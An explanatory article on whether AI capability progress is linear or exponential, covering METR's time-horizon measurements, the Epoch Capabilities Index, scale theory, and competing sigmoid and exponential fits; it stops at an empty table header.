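# Linear and exponential extrapolation of AI progress, and how far the next model's improvement can be predicted

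## What do linear and exponential progress mean for AI?

Extrapolating AI progress means plotting the capability of past AI models against their release dates, drawing a curve through the points, and extending it to a later date. Most of the points are frontier models, which were at or near the highest capability any developer had reached when they came out. Forecasters use these curves to estimate when AI might do a month of a programmer's work unaided, or how much better the next model will be than the current one. Their estimates depend heavily on which curve they draw, usually a linear or an exponential one. Both terms have exact meanings that everyday use tends to blur.

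### The curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in every equal stretch of time. With y for the quantity and t for time,

y = a + bt

where a is the starting value and b the amount gained per unit of time. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch:

y = a · 2^(t/T)

Here T is the doubling time, the time y takes to double. It stays the same however large y has become.

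Taking logarithms of the second formula gives log₂ y = log₂ a + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. So an exponential looks straight on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward multiplies the value (1, 2, 4, 8) instead of adding to it (1, 2, 3, 4). This causes some confusion in conversation, because people may call an exponential trend a straight line. Beth Barnes runs METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. In a New York Times feature that The Indian Express reprinted, she recalled her surprise at "such a clear trend and such a straight line", referring to an exponential plotted on a logarithmic axis.

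The doubling time also sorts the other curves. Growth is sub-exponential if its doubling time lengthens. A straight line on an ordinary axis is the simplest case: something that gains one hour every four months needs four months to go from 1 hour to 2, eight to go from 2 to 4, and sixteen to go from 4 to 8. Growth is superexponential if its doubling time shortens. One example is the hyperbola,

y = A/(s − t)

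which doubles each time the wait until date s halves, and so becomes infinite at s. Milder versions exist: y = a · 2^((t/T)²) speeds up forever and is still finite on every date. On a logarithmic axis sub-exponential growth bends downward and superexponential growth bends upward.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off:

y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, m is the date at which y reaches half of L, and k is the steepness. Long before m, a sigmoid is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so it is hard to fit to data that are still rising. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives this as a reason for not using a sigmoid, because small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

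### One doubling, four futures

Suppose the best AI model succeeds half of the time on software tasks that take a person 1 hour, and four months later the best model does equally well on 2-hour tasks. Over the next four months, linear extrapolation adds another hour, giving 3 hours, while exponential extrapolation doubles the length again, giving 4 hours. The table extends both predictions and adds a hyperbola and a sigmoid (with a ceiling of 3 hours) that pass through the same two points.

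| Months from the start | Sigmoid | Straight line | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| 4 | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| 6 | 2.4 h | 2.5 h | 2.8 h | 4 h |
| 8 | 2.7 h | 3 h | 4 h | infinite |
| 12 | 2.9 h | 4 h | 8 h | – |
| 24 | 3.0 h | 7 h | 64 h | – |

All four curves fit the two measurements perfectly, so the measurements don't show which one is right. A third measurement at month eight would distinguish the line from the exponential only if its error were well under an hour.

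The actual record covers a far wider range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's figures for successive models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On a linear chart one metre tall, with Opus 4.6 at the top, GPT-3.5 would sit less than a millimetre above the bottom and GPT-4 about half a centimetre. On a logarithmic chart, the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (three doublings) looks taller than the rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 (two doublings), although the first rise was three and a half minutes and the second was nine hours.

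Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth. The yearly factor is 2^(12/T) for a doubling time of T months, or 2^(365/T) for T days. A doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, four months means 8 times, and 131 days means about 6.9 times. The seven-month and 131-day figures both come from METR (2026), the first for its record since 2019 and the second for models since 2023. The seven-month figure is rounded from 196 days, which gives growth of 3.6 times a year rather than 3.3. Because growth compounds, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the starting value by about 35 over three years, and a 131-day doubling time multiplies it by about 330.

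### Why one benchmark cannot carry a long trend

For most of AI's history, the natural way to plot progress was with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its score cannot exceed 100%. If a model scores 40% one year and its successor scores 70% the next, a straight line through those scores reaches 100% in the third year and 130% in the fourth, while an exponential curve passes 100% in the third. Real scores instead flatten near the maximum, regardless of how the underlying ability changes. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

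Benchmarks also fail to separate models at the bottom of the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was substantially more capable. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both ace WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Benchmark designers sometimes further narrow the range of ability a test can measure by discarding questions that the best current models can answer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples.

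A forecaster also can't extend a trend by switching to a new benchmark when the old one saturates, because 30% on the new test is not comparable with 90% on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that nobody could forecast the benchmark scores of 2027's models, because no one had yet written tests hard enough to challenge them. Measuring a long trend requires a single scale that covers both easy and hard tasks. Two such scales matter most for what follows.

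### METR's time horizon

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

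A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so one hour and four hours average to two hours, not two and a half. When METR has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set METR adopted in January 2026 rely on such estimates. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and used estimates for the other 26.

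Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. To these results METR fits the curve

success = σ(β(log h − log t))

in which t is the task's human time and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit supplies the other two quantities. One is h, the model's time horizon. When t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the length of task at which the model has a 50% chance. The other is β, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

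Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). A model with a 2-hour horizon at 50% success would then succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 36% of 4-hour tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks. Success therefore falls fairly gradually as tasks get longer, and models regularly complete some tasks well beyond their horizon.

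People misread the time horizon in several ways. It measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can run on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for capable people who are new to the work, and those who know it well can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

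METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to get the trend. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, note that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves. The procedure therefore doesn't force the points to follow an exponential.

The formula puts no upper limit on h, but the tasks limit how large an h can be measured. By May 2026, METR was warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

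### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, does without the human clock. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works out how hard each benchmark is from the scores that models get on it. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. It estimates everyone's ability and every test's difficulty together, from one formula:

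score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose C equals D should score 50%. The slope α determines how fast scores rise as C passes D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

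The fit can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. In the original version, Ho and colleagues linked 179 models through 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. As a benchmark saturates, harder ones distinguish the best models, and C can keep rising with no upper limit.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. That 20-point gap represents about a year of progress. Scores on ARC-AGI rise from 20% to 80% over only 13 points, so a single steep benchmark can cover little of the record. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but Lewis (2026),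 in *General capability*, denies that this is true of any measure of AI capability.

Replacing log h with C and log t with D turns METR's formula into Epoch's. But METR bases difficulty on how long people take, while Epoch estimates it from the models' own results.

### The long run and the next model

Knowing whether long-run progress is linear or exponential helps only a little in predicting how much the next model will improve. In the table above, the line and the exponential are 57 hours apart after two years, but at month six, when a next model might plausibly appear, they are at 2.5 and 2.8 hours. Over so short a period, the choice of curve hardly matters. The forecast depends far more on the residual, which is the gap between a model's measured capability and the value the trend gives for its release date.

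Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Steady doubling every four months would have produced a 1.4-fold increase in that time. But Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the true improvement could have been anywhere from none to roughly tenfold.

The long-run slope is much steadier than that. Kwa and colleagues say they trust it more than any single model's horizon because the errors are largely shared. If a task set happens to be easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together and the slope barely changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread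 between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster can therefore know the doubling time quite well and still be badly wrong about the next release. One release also does little to show whether progress is linear or exponential, since a model with a horizon of 2.65 hours in month six would fit both about equally well.

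## Can the same progress be linear on one scale and exponential on another?

METR's time horizons and the ECI cover largely the same models, but the time horizons rise exponentially while the ECI rises in nearly straight lines. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models not trained to reason this way had gained 6 points a year. The table shows Epoch's scores beside the horizons Lee lists.

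| Model | Released | Time horizon | ECI | Horizon gained per month since the row above | ECI points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | 126.2 | – | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 min | 142.7 | 1.7 min | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h | 150.0 | 18 min | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 155.0 | 90 min | 0.8 |

By the last row, the horizon was growing by about fifty times as many minutes per month as in the first interval, while the ECI was rising by roughly the same number of points per month. The same progress therefore looks like it is accelerating when measured by horizon and steady when measured by ECI.

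A simple conversion connects the two. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models for which METR had published horizons, fitted a straight line from each model's capability score to the logarithm of its horizon, and tested the line on the remaining models. It accounted for 85% of the variation. When they tried single benchmarks in place of the combined score, the median was 62%. Their conversion is

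h = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

with h in minutes and C on the index's original scale, where GPT-5 scored 2.65 (which gives about 3 hours). Because C is in the exponent, whenever C rises along a straight line h must rise exponentially.

Epoch AI has a simpler rule of thumb, from the time of the ECI's launch, that about 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. METR's doubling time of 131 days is also 4.3 months. The linear trend in the ECI and the exponential trend in the time horizon therefore describe the same pace of progress in different units.

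Gregory Lewis, writing in August 2026 as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues that if both graphs show the same progress, saying that AI capability "really" grows linearly or exponentially requires a reason to prefer one axis. He thinks nobody has a good one.

### What "exponential" and "accelerating" require

The argument depends on distinguishing three kinds of scale. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences also mean equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C. But 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because 0°C is only the point where water freezes. Kelvin starts at absolute zero, so it is a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" is also meaningful.

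Ordinal, interval and ratio scales differ mathematically in how far their numbers can be relabeled without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any increasing function of x, an interval scale allows only mx + c, with m positive, and a ratio scale allows only mx, again with m positive.

Saying that progress is accelerating means comparing this year's gain with last year's, which requires an interval scale, while saying that capability doubles every seven months requires a ratio scale. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. In hours, the second year's gain is twice the first year's. Taking base-2 logarithms gives 0, 1 and 2, which is steady progress. Adding 1 to each of those values and taking logarithms again gives 0, 1 and about 1.6, which is slowing progress. The models are in the same order on all three scales, so measurements that establish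 only the order can't establish whether progress is speeding up.

Lewis sees one gap between a benchmark score and the skill the benchmark is supposed to test, and another between that skill and what people mean by capability. Despite these gaps, scores can support claims about which of two models is more capable, but not about how much more capable it is. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but nobody would call the first person 50% better.

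Lewis thinks AI capability is more like skill at football than sprinting speed. Speed has a proper unit, so we can say that a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football skill has no such unit, even though everyone agrees that Zidane was better than the average professional, who is better than most children in a playground.

### Where the ECI gets its intervals

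The ECI appears to have solved this problem, since its statistical model produces a number for every gap between models. Those numbers depend on the link function, which in Epoch's formula is the logistic curve σ. Turned around, the formula gives capability from the score s:

C − D = (1/α) · ln(s/(1 − s))

With α equal to 1, going from 50% to 73% is one unit of capability, and so is going from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%. These steps are equal because the link function is logistic. If it were linear between 0% and 100%, the step from 50% to 73% would be more than three times as large as the one from 88% to 95%.

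Ho and colleagues also tried such a clipped line. Lewis points out that the two shapes fit almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, so the scores can't be used to choose between them. Lewis considers this ambiguity fairly minor. Swapping one plausible curve for another would change the gaps between neighbouring models, but a graph of the whole record would look much the same. The ECI scores are so evenly spread that replacing each one with the model's rank barely changes the graph (scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97).

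The bigger problem is that the ECI assumes the curve relating score to capability has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from shifts and stretches. Without that assumption, the data determine only how the models rank, not how far apart they are. Benchmark designers also aim new tests at the models available at the time, so the tests change along with the models. Lewis suspects that this produced some of the apparent speed-up of 2024.

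Even with a common shape, Epoch could publish an exponential. Define P = 2^(C/5) for each model and Q = 2^(D/5) for each benchmark. Then the ECI's formula becomes

score = P^k / (P^k + Q^k), with k = 5α/ln 2

Both versions of the formula give the same predicted scores, but a gain of 14 ECI points a year in the first becomes a sevenfold rise in P each year in the second. Neither version is obviously more natural. When k is 1, the second is the formula behind chess ratings, where P and Q are the strengths of two players. Doubling a player's strength then doubles their odds of beating any opponent.

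Epoch defends the ECI as a linear scale, but allows that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points, and that only relative changes in the trend's slope are meaningful. ECI points are equal in the sense that, on any one benchmark, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, e^(10α), from any starting score. The factor depends on the benchmark's slope, α. With the slopes from Epoch's methodology, it is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

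Lewis grants that someone might remove this complication by assembling benchmarks with identical slopes. That would yield a true interval scale for success on benchmark questions, but not for capability. The difference hardly matters in chess, where being good is nearly the same as winning games, but it matters much more in programming. If one model beats another on a set of coding problems 999 times out of 1,000, we wouldn't conclude that it is a thousand times better at coding.

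On the index, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many users had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases in between had made GPT-5 feel less new, or that sparse data had made the early scores unreliable. Lewis argues that the modelling assumptions set the sizes of the gaps, so there was little reason to expect them to match users' impressions.

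### Why time horizons rise exponentially

Lewis noticed that plotting the raw score, the share of METR's tasks a model completes, produces a graph much like the familiar one with horizons on a logarithmic axis. Each rise of about 6 percentage points in the score goes with one doubling of the horizon. The graphs are similar even though METR's time axis has real units and a true zero, which seem to give it a large advantage.

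The range of task lengths explains the figure. The tasks run from about a second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly across those doublings, a model whose horizon doubled would complete about another seventeenth of them, or 6 percentage points. The real spread is a little uneven at the short end, but the approximation works well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from overall success rates alone, and its estimates differed from those of the full method by less than a factor of two, and usually by no more than 25%.

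METR's choice of tasks with such different lengths makes the raw score look linear, but it doesn't make the horizon look exponential. Suppose the test instead had 30 tasks that take people 1 hour, 2 hours and so on up to 30. If success fell off with length as in METR's fitted curves, the four models in the table above would score about 2%, 10%, 25% and 49%. Their raw scores would curve upward, but their horizons would still be 4 minutes, 40 minutes, 3 hours and 12 hours.

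METR designed its tasks to span a wide range of human completion times. It then found that models' success falls smoothly with the logarithm of human time, and that the frontier has moved along that range at a fairly steady rate. The design guaranteed neither finding. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours. A main co-author on the original time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), admits to still not knowing why. Lewis accepts that the fit on METR's own tasks is an empirical result.

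The remaining question is what it means for a task to take a person ten times as long. Lewis proposes that human completion time itself grows exponentially with difficulty:

time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

An adult can recall an answer from the 12-times table in a second, but might need weeks with a textbook to answer one question from a mathematics PhD exam. The two times differ by a factor of about a million, but few people would say the adult is a million times better at multiplication than at advanced mathematics.

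Research on human test-takers supports the formula. Their completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, and differences in ability multiply the times rather than adding to them. METR's repeated timings of the same task also vary in roughly this way. Another reason to expect the formula to hold is that large tasks are made up of smaller ones. If a programming project at one level of difficulty consists of three jobs from the level below, and each of those consists of three smaller jobs, every extra level triples the time.

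On this account, the logarithm of a task's length measures its difficulty and the logarithm of a model's horizon measures its ability, so exponential growth in the horizon is linear growth in ability. A task's length would also depend on who does it, so a task that takes one group of people 2 hours might take another group 1 hour or 4 hours. Timing a different group would shift all the horizons together and barely change the doubling time.

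The proposal explains the pattern but doesn't prove that ability is the logarithm. Lewis concedes that the logarithm may instead lie in how people perceive ability. Eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and loudness, and perhaps people judge competence in a similar way. If so, improvement that feels steady is really exponential.

### The test case of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Lewis compares two consecutive versions of Anthropic's Claude to show what the exponential implies if capability is proportional to the horizon. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. On that assumption, this one update was a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers up to and including Opus 4.5.

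The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks much smaller on a logarithmic scale. The horizon doubled about 6.2 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 and 1.3 times between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is 21% as many doublings. The ECI rose by 23.8 points over the first period and by 5.0 over the second, which is also 21% as much. Opus 4.6's raw score on METR's tasks is about 8 percentage points higher than Opus 4.5's.

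Lewis acknowledges that the example isn't entirely fair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and the confidence intervals were very wide. At an 80% success rate, the step was only about 40% as large as all the progress before it. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all the progress before it, at both success rates and with less measurement error. Any quantity that doubles every T months gains as much in the latest T months as in all the time before. Measured the same way, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

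The conclusion about Opus 4.6 still holds if we divide every time horizon by ten or subtract a constant from each, because neither adjustment changes the relative sizes of the steps between models. Most people who cite time horizons would say they don't take the hours literally, and they might make such an adjustment because real work is messier than METR's tasks. To avoid the conclusion, they would have to rescale the hours nonlinearly, and then they could no longer be sure that what they care about is growing exponentially.

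### Hours as a measure of economic value

The best reply is to treat hours as a measure of useful work rather than intelligence. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a job that takes a programmer four hours costs twice as much as one that takes two, and money is a ratio scale. An AI that can do jobs twice as long might then be twice as valuable, whether or not it is twice as intelligent. If so, the steps that look absurd as gains in intelligence could be sensible as gains in value.

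This is only a partial answer, because the link from time horizon to value is weak in several ways. METR states that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A person may have to step in half as often, but the AI will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take longer. Some tasks also aren't worth automating below a 98% success rate.

Longer checking time alone can cancel the benefit of an AI that can do longer tasks. Suppose an AI succeeds on half of all 2-hour coding tasks, and a person takes 30 minutes to check each result and redoes the failures from scratch. The person spends an average of 1.5 hours per task, saving half an hour. A later AI succeeds on half of all 4-hour tasks. If checking each result takes an hour, the saving doubles to one hour. If checking takes an hour and a half because the code is longer and less familiar, the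 saving is still half an hour.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's follow-up found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for its software tasks. The SWE-Lancer result is a particular problem here, because the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it.

The available productivity evidence doesn't track the horizon either. Lewis notes that while horizons went from about 1 hour to about 5 in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers went from a slowdown of around 20% to, with many caveats, a speed-up of around 20%. Coding agents changed the way many programmers work during that time, but the horizon curve shows no matching bend. Perhaps earlier models were already good enough and people needed time to adapt. That would be consistent with the horizon measuring potential value, but if that value arrives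 at some unknown later date, the horizon is much less useful for forecasting than a measure in hours of paid labour would suggest.

Lewis would rather look at money directly, such as what customers pay for a better model. This removes the doubt about units, but extrapolating is still risky. One reader of the essay remarked that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its trend, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

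### What survives a change of scale

Much forecasting does not need an interval scale. Some common claims use only how the models rank and the dates involved, so they stay true under any rescaling that preserves the models' order. Others depend on the choice of scale.

| Claim | What it relies on | After switching from hours to log hours |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 has a longer horizon than Opus 4.5 | Order | Still true |
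| The frontier will reach a horizon of 167 hours in 2030 | Order and dates | Same date |
| One developer is four months behind the frontier | Order and dates | Same lag |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was the largest step so far | Equal intervals | May be false |
| Progress is accelerating | Equal intervals | May become steady or slowing |
| Capability doubles every 131 days | Equal intervals and a true zero | No longer meaningful |

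The second row is METR's own forecast, from the long-run trend, of when AI will reach a working month of labour. METR's author still regards the slope and that date as the most important results of the original paper. An exponential in hours is a straight line in log hours, so changing the axis leaves the date the same only if the curve is transformed with it. Fitting a new straight line to the hours produces a different forecast, with a much later date.

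Predicting when AI will reach a given time horizon also doesn't settle what it will be able to do then. METR's author gives the example of a three-year horizon, which could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks with that kind of interaction, so its measurements don't distinguish the two.

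Lags are perhaps the most useful of the robust claims. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. The frontier had passed that level in early March, with GPT-5.4 Pro. So Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind, and it would still be four months behind if Epoch published the logarithm of the ECI, or its square. (Measurement error can change the lag, of course.)

Claims of acceleration are harder to defend. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 had been roughly twice as fast as before. Small changes to the link function probably wouldn't remove a difference that large, but a scale that gave less weight to points near the top could. A scale that gave those points more weight would increase the acceleration.

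If two developers advance between the same two levels of capability, and one takes twelve months while the other takes six, the second was faster on any scale. But the frontier crosses each range of capability only once. Comparing its present speed with its past speed therefore means comparing different ranges, and someone has to decide how large each range is.

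## Which curves fit the record, and which predicted later models?

Kwa and colleagues at METR chose an exponential in March 2025 after comparing it with a straight line and a hyperbola. At the time, their record ran from GPT-2 (a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes, six years later). The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation, whichever data and method they used, and the other two curves fitted poorly. The doubling time was about seven months.

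GPT-4 came out about two-thirds of the way between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR measured its horizon at 5.4 minutes. Of the three curves drawn through the other two models' horizons, the exponential comes closest, giving GPT-4 a horizon of 5.1 minutes. A straight line gives 38 minutes. A hyperbola stays near zero for years before rising steeply, and gives only 6 seconds.

Kwa and colleagues didn't try more flexible curves. They had only a dozen frontier models, and a curve with two parameters already fitted them closely, so they expected extra parameters to fit noise. A double exponential, for example, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it always fits the existing data at least as well, even if its forecasts are worse.

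A successful prediction is better evidence than a close fit, and METR had one, although it was for an older model. In early work the researchers had tested only models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks of a minute or more, and found that horizons doubled about every six months. They then wrote 66 tasks lasting a few seconds each to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as well. With two models from 2025 added, the recent trend had a doubling time of 172 days. Extending that trend back from GPT-4 gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.8 seconds. The measured horizon was 2 seconds, so the error was a little over one doubling out of the nearly nine between the two models. However, a trend fitted only to the 2024 models, with a doubling time of about three months, would have missed badly.

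### New tasks change the doubling time

In January 2026 METR remeasured 14 models on its enlarged task set. The recent doubling times became shorter, although the models were mostly the same.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is a weak test of how the new tasks change the trend, because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the second row, yearly growth rises from 4.6 times to 6.9 times. On the new tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

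The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely different set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

In both columns, later starting dates give shorter doubling times. A forecaster in early 2025 therefore had to choose which period to fit as well as which curve to use. The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes on the new tasks and extends three trends to later models. The straight line has the average slope from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 143-day doubling time is one that Kwa and colleagues give for 2024 models.

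| Model | Released | Straight line | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 143 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 64 min | 72 min | 77 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 73 min | 107 min | 133 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 87 min | 204 min | 321 min | 719 min |

All three curves gave forecasts that were too low every time. Part of the shortfall may come from an error in the starting point, since a low measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would lower every forecast made from it. But correcting such an error would not make the straight line accurate, because its forecast for Opus 4.6 was low by a factor of eight. The long-run exponential was low by a factor of 3.5 and the faster exponential by 2.2.

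### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

None of those trends levels off. METR says that a sigmoid fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and an early fit would be unreliable anyway. A sigmoid grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection date, m. Long before then, the exponential term in its formula, L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

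y ≈ L · e^(−km) · e^(kt)

This is an exponential in t. The ceiling and the inflection date appear only in the product L · e^(−km), which stays the same if the ceiling doubles and the inflection comes one doubling time later. Early data therefore can't distinguish a ceiling of 4 hours from one of 8 or 8,000 hours with a suitably later inflection.

The curves separate slowly. The percentage gap between the sigmoid and its matching exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling the sigmoid has reached, so the sigmoid is 10% lower at a tenth of its ceiling and 50% lower at the inflection. METR's measurements of single models are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is too imprecise to detect a 10% gap. If horizons initially double every 131 days, the sigmoid takes less than 14 months to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half, so a forecaster might not detect the slowdown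 until the inflection was close or already past.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth had already passed its inflection point. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. On this account, the models since o1-preview, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024, lie on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

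The last few models largely determine that date. The horizon grew by about 12 minutes a month from o3 to GPT-5, and by about 10 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Under exponential growth, the second figure should have been clearly larger. But METR's intervals at the time were 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so measurement error could easily explain the difference.

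Ge and colleagues compared the sigmoid with METR's exponential and with three versions of a more complex model with separate components for base models and reasoning. The square root of each mean squared error gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error | What the fit optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 min | Squared error in the horizon |
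| Two-part model with sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 min | Probability of the task results |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 min | Squared error in the logarithm |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible curves joined end to end) | 511.80 | 23 min | Probability of the task results |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 min | Probability of the task results |

The single sigmoid looks far better than the other curves, but it is the only one fitted to minimise the error that the table reports. The two-part model with exponentials, in the bottom row, becomes a single exponential when its reasoning part is set close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve. Its error is more than eight times that of METR's curve because of how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they measured all five errors on the same models they used to fit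 the curves.

Which curve fits best depends on whether errors are measured in minutes or in logarithms, because the two measures weight models differently. For example, a curve might give GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 150 minutes instead of its measured 173, and GPT-2 one minute instead of 2 seconds. The error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is larger in minutes (23 minutes against 58 seconds), but the error for GPT-2 is larger in logarithms, because its estimate is 30 times the measured value while the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is only 13% too low.

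| Model | Measured | Curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
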